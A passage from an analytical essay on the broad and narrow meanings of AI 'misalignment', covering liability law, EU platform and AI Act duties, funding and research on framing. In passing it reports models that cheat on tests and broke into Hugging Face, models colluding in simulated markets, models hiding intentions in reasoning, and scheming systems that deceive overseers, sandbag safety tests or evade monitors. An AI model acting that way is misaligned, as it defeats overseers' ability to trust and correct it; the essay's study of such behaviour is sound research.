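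Courts have sometimes relaxed the test. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), decided by California's supreme court, concerned a drug that had injured the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. The plaintiff could not tell which company had made her mother's pills, so the court allowed her to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their share of the market. But each of those companies had allegedly sold a dangerous drug, whereas the residents wrote accurate, polite letters. Dividing the harm among the residents would not show that any of them had done wrong.

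A negligence claim can also fail because nobody had a duty to refrain, as with the hundred firms. Businesses routinely impose costs on each other, and the law usually allows it.

Legislatures have dealt with similar problems without looking for a single culprit. Hilbert mentions the US Superfund law, under which parties that contributed to pollution pay towards the clean-up, and a tax on every vaccine dose that funds compensation for vaccine injuries. About 60% of the vaccine awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. Hilbert proposes such models for the supply chain behind a single AI system, but they might suit the hundred firms at least as well. In each case a legislature decided in advance who would pay, without having to call the chemical or vaccine industry misaligned.

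### What the Digital Services Act requires of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, contains a duty that comes closer to the wide sense of "misalignment". It applies to companies whose online platforms or search engines have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not anyone has proved that the companies caused harm.

Article 34 requires them to assess the "systemic risks" that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do so every year, and before they launch any feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Act lists:

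- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being

The assessment has to consider the recommender system, among other things. Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, such as changing the service's design or algorithms. Independent auditors check compliance each year. The European Commission supervises these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

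If the owner of the polarising feed runs a platform of this size, the owner must examine the feed's effect on civic discourse and reduce any serious risk. This duty applies even if every post is legal, every user joined willingly, and the feed works exactly as the owner intends. Nobody has to work out how much of a country's polarisation came from this feed rather than from television.

The Act does not define "systemic" or state how much polarisation is too much, so the company makes the first judgement about its own product. The duty also covers only risks connected with the company's own service. If twenty platforms with 10 million users each together polarised a continent, none would be large enough to have to carry out the assessment.

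### How the EU AI Act divides duties

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A "provider" develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system in the course of its work. People who use AI privately are not deployers, so the residents who object to a car park have no duties under the Act.

The Act divides duties most clearly for systems it calls high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, write instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it. The employer that uses the system, called the deployer, must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. A deployer that puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it takes over the provider's duties.

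These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. The National Law Review covered the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Since August 2025, separate duties have applied to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

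"Systemic risk" means something narrower here than in the Digital Services Act. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, be able to spread at scale, and significantly affect the EU market through the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, rights or society. The hundred firms could together do great harm without creating a systemic risk in this sense if each used its own simple program. But if they all used one very capable model, its provider might have to consider the combined effect.

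The Act mentions alignment in Recital 110, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose. The recital's examples of systemic risk include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which uses "alignment" in the narrow sense. Its other examples include disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties themselves. A provider has to address serious risks to society whether or not they come from a failure of alignment.

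The Act also does not cover most research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how much of the Act would apply to an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where at least one of the models was unreleased.

### Which duties fall on whom

| | Harm by one system | Aggregate harm |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Design and test with care, and warn of dangers. In the EU, also manage the risks of high-risk systems from 2027 or 2028 | In the EU, assess and reduce the systemic risks of the most capable general-purpose models |
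| Deployer | Choose, use and monitor the system with care. In the EU, also follow instructions and provide oversight from 2027 or 2028 | In the EU, assess and reduce systemic risks if it runs a very large platform |
| State | Investigate, enforce the rules and provide courts | Supervise platforms and providers where a law exists, and otherwise decide whether to make one |

Harm caused by one system nearly always fits in the first column, although a claimant may fail to prove it. The second column has large gaps. The planning office and the hundred firms may fall outside it entirely, and then only the state can act. The state mostly has a power to act, not a duty, because courts rarely let people sue a legislature for failing to pass a law. Someone who criticises a government for never introducing the levy therefore has a political argument but usually no legal claim.

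### Using the wide sense to point at someone else

OpenAI's answer to Bonta came close to a wide-sense argument. Its spokesperson told CBS News that the state seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that "every major AI lab" had found. OpenAI added that it took misalignment seriously and wanted safety standards for the whole industry.

OpenAI's answer is a weak defence to liability. AB 316 lets a defendant present evidence about the fault of others, but only others who contributed to the plaintiff's harm, and other developers' incidents did not contribute to Hugging Face's. American courts have also long held that a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. The court held the owner liable even though few tugs carried reliable radios at the time. OpenAI's answer could even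 help its opponents, because OpenAI could foresee a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

The same argument is much stronger for deciding what to do next. If competition pushes every developer to test with weak safeguards, an order against OpenAI alone may shift the work to a rival that takes the same risks. OpenAI made a similar point about Florida when it said it wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company" (Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*). A court could accept this argument and still find OpenAI liable for what it has already done.

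Governments can also shift responsibility onto companies. The Florida Attorney General's Office attributes many harms to OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". But OpenAI cannot end a race by itself, and the US government, which could set rules for all the competitors, has largely taken a hands-off approach. The week Florida asked for its injunction, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed a voluntary pledge with President Trump to add safety measures. In a public nuisance suit, one judge decides how much testing risk the public should bear from one company, though a legislature could decide this for every company.

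Local authorities could do the same on a smaller scale. If the council blamed the AI company for the backlog of objections, the company could reply that every letter was lawful and accurate. The company would probably win in court, and the council would still have to change how it handles objections.

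## Does the wide sense turn policy problems into machine learning problems, or the reverse?

A council that receives more AI-written objections than it can handle could change how it takes comments, or it could ask AI companies to train their assistants to write fewer letters. Calling the backlog "misalignment" might make retraining look like the obvious solution, since AI companies already employ people to work on misalignment. Critics of the wide sense fear that people will leave policy problems to engineers in this way. Some also fear the opposite, that people will blame misalignment on markets and governments and lose interest in what goes wrong inside models.

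### From policy to machine learning

The fear that engineers will inherit policy problems rests on a chain of claims:

1. People who use the wide sense call a social harm, such as the backlog, a misalignment.
2. Those who work on misalignment are mostly machine learning researchers, whose main tool is training.
3. Whoever meets the harm under that name will therefore look for a remedy in training.
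4. Training cannot remedy it, or not alone, and the measures that could will have to wait.

There is some evidence that research on misalignment is mostly technical. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers and describes the field as predominantly technical, although its premise concerns society as well as machines. But the review's selection method made this result likely. The reviewers started from four influential papers on making models follow human preferences and instructions, then collected others that cited them, so they were unlikely to include work such as a lawyer's article on platform regulation.

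The link between the name and the remedy is weaker, because a writer can call a harm a misalignment and still want lawmakers to address it. Korinek and Balwit, whose "social alignment" is close to the wide sense, look for remedies largely outside the model. Existing laws and customs already govern what people and companies do with AI, which gives it a "default" level of social alignment before anyone trains it to consider society. To raise that level, Korinek and Balwit look to customer pressure, regulation, law, and norms among developers about which systems are acceptable to build.

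In at least one case, though, a technical label seems to have displaced a legal question. The European Parliament uses Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, the Parliament relied on Anthropic's claim that its training method aligns the models with human values. Governments have accepted this claim as sufficient for legal compliance, without an independent evaluation. The claim was about particular models, so the narrow sense had the effect here that critics expect from the wide one.

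Aaron Snoswell made a political version of the objection in The Conversation in 2023. OpenAI had recently outlined a plan for "superalignment", in which a roughly human-level AI would help align later systems that were smarter than people. Snoswell argued that treating alignment as a technical problem "puts power in the wrong place", because technologists would decide which risks and values count. He thought public debate and democratic institutions should decide this, and that feedback from more users was a poor substitute. He allowed that alignment research might be useful and objected mainly to the framing.

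Snoswell was writing about aligning AI systems, not economies, so the objection could count for or against the wide sense. If calling the backlog a misalignment leads the council to change its procedures, a public body has made the decision. If it leads an AI company to train its assistant to discourage weak objections, the company decides which residents get heard.

Großmann worries more about delay than about power. Großmann argues that technical alignment should complement political and institutional measures, not replace them, and that waiting for a solution that may never come could delay measures societies already need. In Großmann's view, aligning whole groups of AI agents would only shift the problem, which would return as soon as the group dealt with people, institutions and changing incentives. If AI agents overwhelm public offices, Großmann wants developers and the offices to work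 out a response together.

The delay occurs only if somebody with the power to act holds back until researchers finish. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, to show that people treat alignment as a problem to solve once and for all. But the institute wants AI development to stop until the problem is solved, which is itself a drastic policy. A legislature that declined to regulate because a company had promised it an aligned model would be a clearer case of delay.

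### Institutions as something to align AI with

Some researchers include norms and institutions in their technical work, and their results suggest how much of a policy problem can become a machine learning problem.

The idea goes back at least to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Suppose a contract pays someone only for moving boxes, and a vase is in the way. A human mover will avoid the vase because they know that courts award damages and people shun careless movers. A robot that earns reward only for moving boxes may knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that nobody can solve alignment without norms and institutions outside the machine.

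They and Rakshit Trivedi later turned this into a research agenda, *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published. In their account, a group has norms when its members share a way of classifying acts as acceptable or not and punish the unacceptable ones, if only by refusing to do business. An agent has "normative competence" if it can notice a punishment, work out which act provoked it, and adjust. They call an agent competent to within ε if, across the communities it might enter, it does at most ε worse than an agent that knew the rules from the start. ε cannot be zero if the only way to learn a rule is to break it.

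The agenda also proposes "Model Specification Institutions". Citizens' assemblies, juries or expert panels, chosen through democratic procedures rather than by AI companies, would write standards for AI agents and judge examples. Agents could consult these judgments as they worked. In one example, an AI agent chooses suppliers for a retailer, and a local official urges it to drop a firm that opposed the official's re-election. A retailers' association could set up an institution whose standard requires agents to resist such pressure. Retailers could decline to join, so a community that wanted the standard to be mandatory would have to pass a law.

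In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have normative competence. A small language model, the newcomer, answered difficult exam questions and could improve its answers by exchanging reasoning with two other agents. Those agents followed an arbitrary rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because", and refused to help when the newcomer broke it. Nobody told the newcomer the rule. With only a memory of past exchanges, it mostly failed to learn the rule, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. It did much better when an extra component edited its messages to fit the community, although the results varied with the rule and the editing model.

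The researchers then gave the other agents habits that nobody enforced. For example, the rule might be to include a smiley face, while one agent also wrote in lower case. The newcomer copied the habits along with the rule. It did so even when a habit, such as writing a sonnet before each answer, took up space in replies limited to 200 words. With the model that had previously done best, accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half. Young children, by contrast, copy pointless actions less when copying has a downside. The experiment used one set of questions and a single newcomer in a settled community, so agents may do better in a workplace where somebody explains the rules.

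Even a perfectly competent agent would learn whatever rules its community enforced, including corrupt ones. In a town where firms that cross the official lose business, it would drop the supplier. The agenda therefore depends on its new institutions being democratic, which training cannot bring about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly concludes that technical advances will not be enough to align AI with fairly negotiated standards, because people also need social, economic and political conditions in which they can agree freely.

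Normative competence would not help the hundred firms whose AI systems each impose a small cost on the others. A normatively competent agent would find no rule against adopting such a system, and would adopt it. Once a legislature imposes a large enough levy, even an agent that cares only about its owner's profit and doesn't understand norms will not adopt it.

The planning office might benefit more. If the council asked neighbours with the same objection to sign one letter, assistants that could find and follow this request would save the office a lot of reading. But the council would have to make the request first.

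*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared written instructions with enforced rules. Pairs of language models ran rival firms in a simulated market and repeatedly chose how much of several products to make. Earlier work had found that, without being told to, such models learn to divide the market between them, which weakens competition. The study ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions: no safeguards, a ban on collusion in the models' instructions, and a separate program that watched the market and applied published penalties. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without safeguards and in 5.6% of runs with penalties, while the written ban produced no reliable improvement.

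The result favours enforcement over instructions, but the study did not compare enforcement with training, because nobody had trained these models specifically not to collude. The researchers also controlled the whole market, whereas a real competition authority has to find evidence and win court cases against firms that resist. Still, lawmakers could use simulations like this to test a penalty before imposing it.

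Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious proposal in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They want to align AI systems and institutions jointly with what people value. In their example, a user's desire for meaningful connection becomes engagement figures for a recommender system, daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market. They attribute such distortions partly to designers representing values as bare preferences or loose text, and propose richer representations that record why people care about something. One application is an intermediary that bargains on behalf of thousands of users and pays AI companies according to how much the users' lives improve.

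This diagnosis partly turns a market problem into a machine learning problem. A company that profits from endless scrolling may already know that its users want friends, and describing that want better would not change what the company earns. The intermediary would change the company's earnings, but only if companies agreed to deal with it, and Edelman and colleagues leave open how consumers could gain enough bargaining power. They also suggest higher taxes on business that works against human interests, which would require a legislature. They admit that the approach is "still mostly theoretical" and describe the project as institutional as well as technical.

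Translating institutions into technical terms can also hide how they work. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) draws on social, economic and contract theory to suggest ways to improve language models, such as having them internalise social norms. Sarkar and Faik object that work in this style tends to reduce institutions to incentives and sanctions for individuals, and so misses how organisations make decisions. A company that aligns a model chooses who labels the examples, how much to pay the labellers and how to settle their disagreements. Studying the finished model may reveal which values it has, but not whether the company made those choices to save money or to please a government.

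### From machine learning to policy

The wide sense of "misalignment" could also lead people to treat machine learning problems as policy problems. If the worst misalignments are faults of markets and states, a model that cheats on its tests may look like a minor symptom. Someone allocating research money or talented graduates could then conclude that work on markets should take priority over work on models.

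That conclusion further requires that faults in markets and states cause most of the harm, and that correcting them would also fix the failures inside models. Both premises are true of the hundred firms, because every system there is obedient. In the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, competition may help explain why OpenAI tested its models with weak safeguards, but a law against careless testing would not remove the models' habit of cheating. Somebody would still have to find out how training produced that habit.

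Großmann argues that technical work can never finish, which is another reason to doubt its value. For sufficiently general systems, no procedure can decide in every case whether a system meets a given standard of alignment. Rare failures also add up. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it 100 million times a day, it fails 100 times a day.

But the same arithmetic shows why the research is worth doing. A method that guaranteed nothing but made failures ten times rarer would still prevent 90 of them a day. Großmann accepts that alignment is an important form of risk control, and asks people to consider what else the resources could achieve.

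Critics also complain that the word "alignment" is overloaded. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* cites Kirk and colleagues, who call it an "empty signifier". Edelman and colleagues worry that "sociotechnical alignment" could become an umbrella term that gives developers and policymakers little guidance. A funder who invites proposals on misalignment might receive one about hidden goals in models and another about competition law, and have no common standard for comparing them.

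A funder could solve that problem by asking applicants what they mean. It would be more serious if progress on one kind of alignment made another kind worse.

### When one kind of alignment undermines another

Jha and colleagues argue that this can happen, using the example of hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. People who worry about AI's effects on society want fewer hallucinations because these false statements spread misinformation. For these people, the danger is that the system is incompetent.

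People who worry about an AI takeover fear a competent system with bad aims, and a model that makes fewer errors is more competent. If the model is hostile, a better understanding of its situation could help it deceive its overseers or deliberately underperform on safety tests. On this view, reducing hallucinations may be undesirable unless developers also take specific countermeasures.

If the system has no hostile aims, however, fewer hallucinations are simply an improvement. It is also unclear how much fixing hallucinations increases the abilities that scheming requires, and Jha and colleagues propose measuring how often it does. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" might increase those abilities very little, while giving it much better knowledge of the world might increase them a lot.

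Another of their examples involves the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Training a model to keep this reasoning inoffensive makes it look better to users, but may also teach the model to hide its intentions. Its overseers would then lose one way of noticing bad intentions.

Jha and colleagues also warn researchers not to treat policy aims as if they defined a scientific subject. One such aim is preventing "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of what society does. Chatbots that flatter their users can trap them in false beliefs, so researchers with this aim might train models to contradict users more. This could require giving models a firmer grasp of the facts, which worries people who fear an AI takeover. The training would also let AI companies override their users' beliefs, which could concentrate power.

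A second group with the same aim might therefore train models not to judge what users believe, and leave the bubbles in place. The two groups would then be training models in opposite directions. The wide sense invites the same mistake, because an engineer who is told that polarisation is a misalignment still does not know which property of a model to change, or whether to change the model at all.

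Lawmakers can run into similar trouble. The EU AI Act's discussion of audits does not distinguish between the meanings of alignment, so an auditor might test whether a model can copy itself to other computers when the main worry was racial bias.

Some people reply that the different aims rarely conflict and that most work serves them all. Jha and colleagues find this implausible, though they agree that some work does. Filtering the training data can both serve social aims and help prevent a takeover without making the model much less useful, and outside evaluations may also help with both. But evaluations vary so much that officials may focus on the wrong ones, and Jha and colleagues have found no published argument that the aims are broadly complementary.

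This answer is only partly convincing. Choosing the wrong audit is a mistake rather than a conflict between aims, because an auditor with enough money could run both audits. The lack of a published argument for convergence also does not show that conflicts are common. Jha and colleagues give good reasons to expect some conflicts, but they think the concepts need sorting out before anyone can count the conflicts. Until then, it makes sense to check whether a project that serves one aim harms another, rather than assume that it will.

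Their conflicts also arise from changes to AI systems, but many remedies for misalignment in the wide sense do not change those systems. For example, a levy on the hundred firms would not make any model better at deceiving people.

### When the two kinds of work compete

Technical and political work mostly require different people, because few people can both find a hidden goal in a model and draft a competition law. The two fields compete mainly for people who could do either, such as students choosing a subject and the few advisers who understand both.

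Technical and policy work compete for money when they share a budget. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, runs a £15 million Alignment Project, and money it spends on training methods cannot fund a study of levies. But a levy on the hundred firms would mainly need a legislature willing to impose it, and reassigning alignment researchers to tax policy would not create a majority in favour.

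Lawmakers' time is harder to increase. A legislature that spends a session on rogue machines and dangerous tests may not get to market reform or overloaded planning offices, and the reverse can also happen. A single bill can sometimes address several problems, as with the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which combines shutdown powers with incident reporting. The competition is most damaging when someone uses one kind of work as an excuse to postpone the other, as when a company asks lawmakers to wait for its next, better-aligned model.

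Policy work and machine learning research often depend on each other, though. OpenAI did not use its monitors in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, so a rule requiring them might have helped more than further research. But such a rule is only as effective as the monitors, and Großmann cites evidence that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know that someone is watching.

Researchers devised the filter for the patrol model, but a police department has to adopt it. If a city had ordered a correction before anyone understood the feedback loop, it might well have corrected the wrong thing.

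A platform might likewise not adopt a less divisive ranking for the polarising feed unless a rule required it. But a regulator would struggle to enforce that rule until researchers could measure how much polarisation a given ranking causes.

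## Is there evidence that the choice of words moves attention, research or money?

The fear that calling a problem "misalignment" sends it to the wrong people assumes that the name of a harm affects what people worry about, study or fund. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption for related terms, mostly "existential risk" and "AI safety". None of the studies below isolated the effect of the word "misalignment", so they apply to it only by analogy.

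### Do stories about extinction distract people from present harms?

Critics argue that talk of existential risk distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of this argument into steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment in AI, which then distract people from present harms. Each step needs causal evidence, and the first may reverse cause and effect. ChatGPT may have attracted the investment, which then made people worry more about extinction.

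Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individual readers in three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

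Reading about AI catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. The table shows the effect on their ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
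| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, a small rise in concern, is statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, which would support the critics, narrowly misses significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce that fall.

Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. But their participants could rate every danger as serious, whereas a minister with limited time or a funder with a fixed budget has to choose. Having to choose can change the result a great deal. In Joo's studies of blame, the company received less blame only when the shares had to add up to 100%. Hoes and Gilardi also varied whole stories, a much larger change than replacing one word, and they asked for ratings rather than tracking what people did later.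 *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that their result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and institutional agendas.

### Do safety and ethics researchers work apart?

If different words lead researchers into separate communities, the split might be visible in who works with whom. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked for such a split between AI safety, which they associate with robustness, control and catastrophic risk, and AI ethics, which they associate with fairness, accountability and present harms. They counted co-authors, so their data show who writes papers together but not who reads or cites whom. Jha and colleagues incorrectly describe the result as a finding about citations.

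They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. Only 9.5% of these matched both safety and ethics keywords. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. Their figures imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between two safety researchers, 36 were between two ethics researchers, and 17 were between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. If people had chosen collaborators regardless of field, about 51 of every 100 collaborations would have been within the same field.

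The true separation is probably smaller than this suggests. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, which makes their labels more alike. The researchers compared their result with networks that had randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling removes this built-in similarity, so the comparison cannot correct for it. Also, 51% of the authors had matched keywords from both lists at some point.

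Roytburg and Miller also report that contact between the two sides depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people writing with many others, and would exist without any divide between safety and ethics.

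The divide is probably still real, but the choice of words may not have caused it, because the two groups also differ in their methods, training and conferences. The study also cannot show which group the wide sense of "misalignment" belongs to, because its keyword list treats "value misalignment" as a safety term even when a sociologist uses it about a polarising social media feed.

People who accept that the divide exists disagree about how to respond. Roytburg and Miller want joint conference tracks and mixed panels of reviewers. Jha and colleagues prefer a separate pool of reviewers for each meaning of "alignment", and think it is too early to unify fields whose aims may conflict. If Jha and colleagues are right, people brought together by a shared word could judge each other's work by the wrong standard.

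### What do AI safety papers study?

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) worried that people increasingly equate AI safety with existential risk, which could put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research on 1 November 2023 and followed references from 11 influential papers. They screened 2,783 papers, kept 383 and sorted those into eight types of risk.

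The most common type was noise and outliers, as when a system misclassifies a corrupted image. The fourth most common, "lack of control enforcement", included goals that depart from human preferences. The least common was "undesirable behaviour", which includes the papers on existential risk. So by late 2023, talk of extinction had not displaced ordinary engineering problems in the peer-reviewed literature on AI safety.

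But the selection rules affect this result. The search accepted words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which favours work on noisy data. It mostly left out preprints and excluded online forums, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place.

Because of its selection rules, the review also cannot show whether technical work displaces policy work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers that were not motivated by a need for safe algorithms, and papers tied to one narrow application. A study of how to tax the hundred firms, or of how a planning office should handle AI-written objections, would have failed at least one of these tests. A count of papers also does not measure how much money or talent went into each topic.

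### Can a safety label disguise ordinary work?

A word can also redirect research by making ordinary work look more urgent than it is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines its title term as presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety, and examines which safety tests make this easy.

The researchers combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into one capability score. They used a standard technique to weight the tests so that the score captured as much of the variation in results as possible, which was about 71%. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the rankings, which can range from −100% (reverse order) to 100% (same order).

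| Safety test | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | The model gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | The model treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Sycophancy | The model doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

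For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench, which Ren and colleagues classed as a test of alignment, therefore measured general ability about as well as the tests designed to do so. A developer could expect to raise its "alignment" score just by training a larger model. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, so reducing it would require work aimed at sycophancy itself.

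Alignment here had a narrow meaning, following the operator's goals and satisfying people's preferences, so a narrow definition doesn't by itself rule out safetywashing.

The correlations show that safetywashing is possible, but not how often it happens. Ren and colleagues give an example, criticising Google DeepMind for presenting as a safety result its performance on a version of a bias test that the test's creators had included only for comparison. But they did not measure whether such claims attracted money or drew researchers away from other problems. A high correlation also doesn't make a test worthless, since a model that understands moral considerations better may well be safer. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date, though anyone could repeat the calculation on current models.

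### What a large alignment fund pays for

Calls for research proposals bear more directly on the question about money, because funders have to define their terms. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026, more funders had joined and the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the launch. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.

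UK AISI defines alignment in the narrow sense, as developing AI systems that "operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". Its *Our priority research areas* requires each project to address either how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even if they attempt them, or how to design systems that do not attempt them.

The fund is open to many disciplines. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists mathematics, economics and cognitive science among the fields of the 60 winners, chosen from more than 800 applications. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI told applicants that it also welcomed governance and policy studies that fitted the fund's priorities.

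Those priorities largely determine each discipline's role. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* includes questions for economists about how to get honest information from an AI that may be trying to deceive people, and how to stop AI agents from colluding with the systems that monitor them. Cognitive scientists can study the mistakes people make when they judge a model's answers during training. One winning project, led by economists at Yale and MIT, goes somewhat further and aims to design institutions and "rules of the game" around AI systems in use. But a proposal to study the levy on the hundred firms would probably fail, because none of the systems in that case attempts anything dangerous.

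That proposal might have had a better chance in a different programme at the same institute. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 "systemic safety" grants of up to £200,000 each. The winning projects included work on disinformation during public unrest, AI training for union workers and the risks of using AI in local government. Another looked at how AI agents might compete or collude without their designers intending it. So UK AISI does fund research on aggregate harms, but calls them "systemic".

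The systemic grants cost at most £4 million, less than a sixth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. The word "alignment" may not explain the gap, because the two programmes differ in other ways. The systemic grants were seed funding from the institute's first grant scheme, while the Alignment Project has outside backers, including AI companies, which have commercial reasons to want controllable models. The comparison also doesn't separate technical from social research, because several systemic grants went to technical work, such as secure ways of running AI models, and neither announcement divides the money by discipline.

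Even if "alignment" attracts money, people who study aggregate harms may gain little by adopting the word. A reviewer who follows UK AISI's definition should reject the study of the levy whatever its title. The word can influence decisions more when a funder leaves it undefined.

### An experiment on the word itself

A decisive experiment would give all participants the same description of an aggregate harm and change only its name. The hundred firms would be a suitable case, because a large enough levy stops the harm there and retraining the systems does not. If people choose retraining over the levy because of the name, it has led them to a worse answer, not just a different one.

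Researchers would randomly assign each participant one of five versions:

- the facts with no name for the harm
- the facts, followed by "This is an AI misalignment problem"
- the same sentence with a definition of the wide sense
- the facts, followed by "This is an externality"
- the facts, followed by "This is a systemic risk"

Participants would first write down what they thought should happen, before choosing from a list of remedies, so that the list did not influence their written answers. They would rate separately how responsible the developers, the firms and the government were. Finally, they would divide £1 million between research on training AI systems and research on taxes and regulation, with the total fixed because real budgets are limited.

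The critics predict that more participants will choose retraining when the problem is called "misalignment" than when it has no name. Comparing "misalignment" only with "externality" could mislead, because "externality" might push participants towards taxes even if "misalignment" had no effect. If the shift disappears when participants also read the definition, the trouble is that the word is unclear, and a funder or legislator could fix that by adding a sentence to define it.

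If 30% of people choose retraining when the harm has no name, researchers would need about 355 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise to 35% would take about 1,375 per version, or nearly 6,900 people across all versions. A sample that size is feasible with the general public, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited more.

Expert reviewers are scarcer. UK AISI's systemic grants involved just over 150 external reviewers in the first round of selection, so each reviewer in an experiment would have to judge several short proposals, some technical and some about institutions, with the name of the harm assigned at random in each. They could use the criteria in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, which cover relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. If "misalignment"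 raised the relevance scores of technical proposals and lowered those of institutional ones, the word would be moving money in the way critics fear. Officials could do a similar exercise about the overloaded planning office, choosing between changing the council's procedures and asking AI companies to change their assistants.

Survey answers would still not capture habits that build up over years in departments and journals. A funder could capture more of their effect by randomising the wording of a real call for proposals. It would invite half the universities to study "misalignment" in the wide sense and the other half to study "the combined effects of many AI systems", with the same scope and budget. It would then compare which disciplines applied in each group. The funder should randomise by university rather than by department, because colleagues forward emails to each other.

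## What would be lost if "misalignment" meant only the failures of single systems?

If everyone called only single AI systems misaligned, people who study the hundred firms would lose little, because calling the problem an "externality" already suggests the levy as a remedy. The case for the wide sense is stronger when the government that would set the levy is part of the problem.

### Gradual disempowerment

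In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI seizing it. They define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, and they apply the word to economies, cultures and states as well as to AI. They claim only that societies broadly produce what people want, not that they satisfy everyone or treat people justly.

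People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on something nobody has to intend, which is that these systems cannot work without people:

- Economies need workers and customers. By their figures, pay for labour makes up about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. A café sells coffee that people like because its customers have money, and they have money mainly because somebody needs their work.
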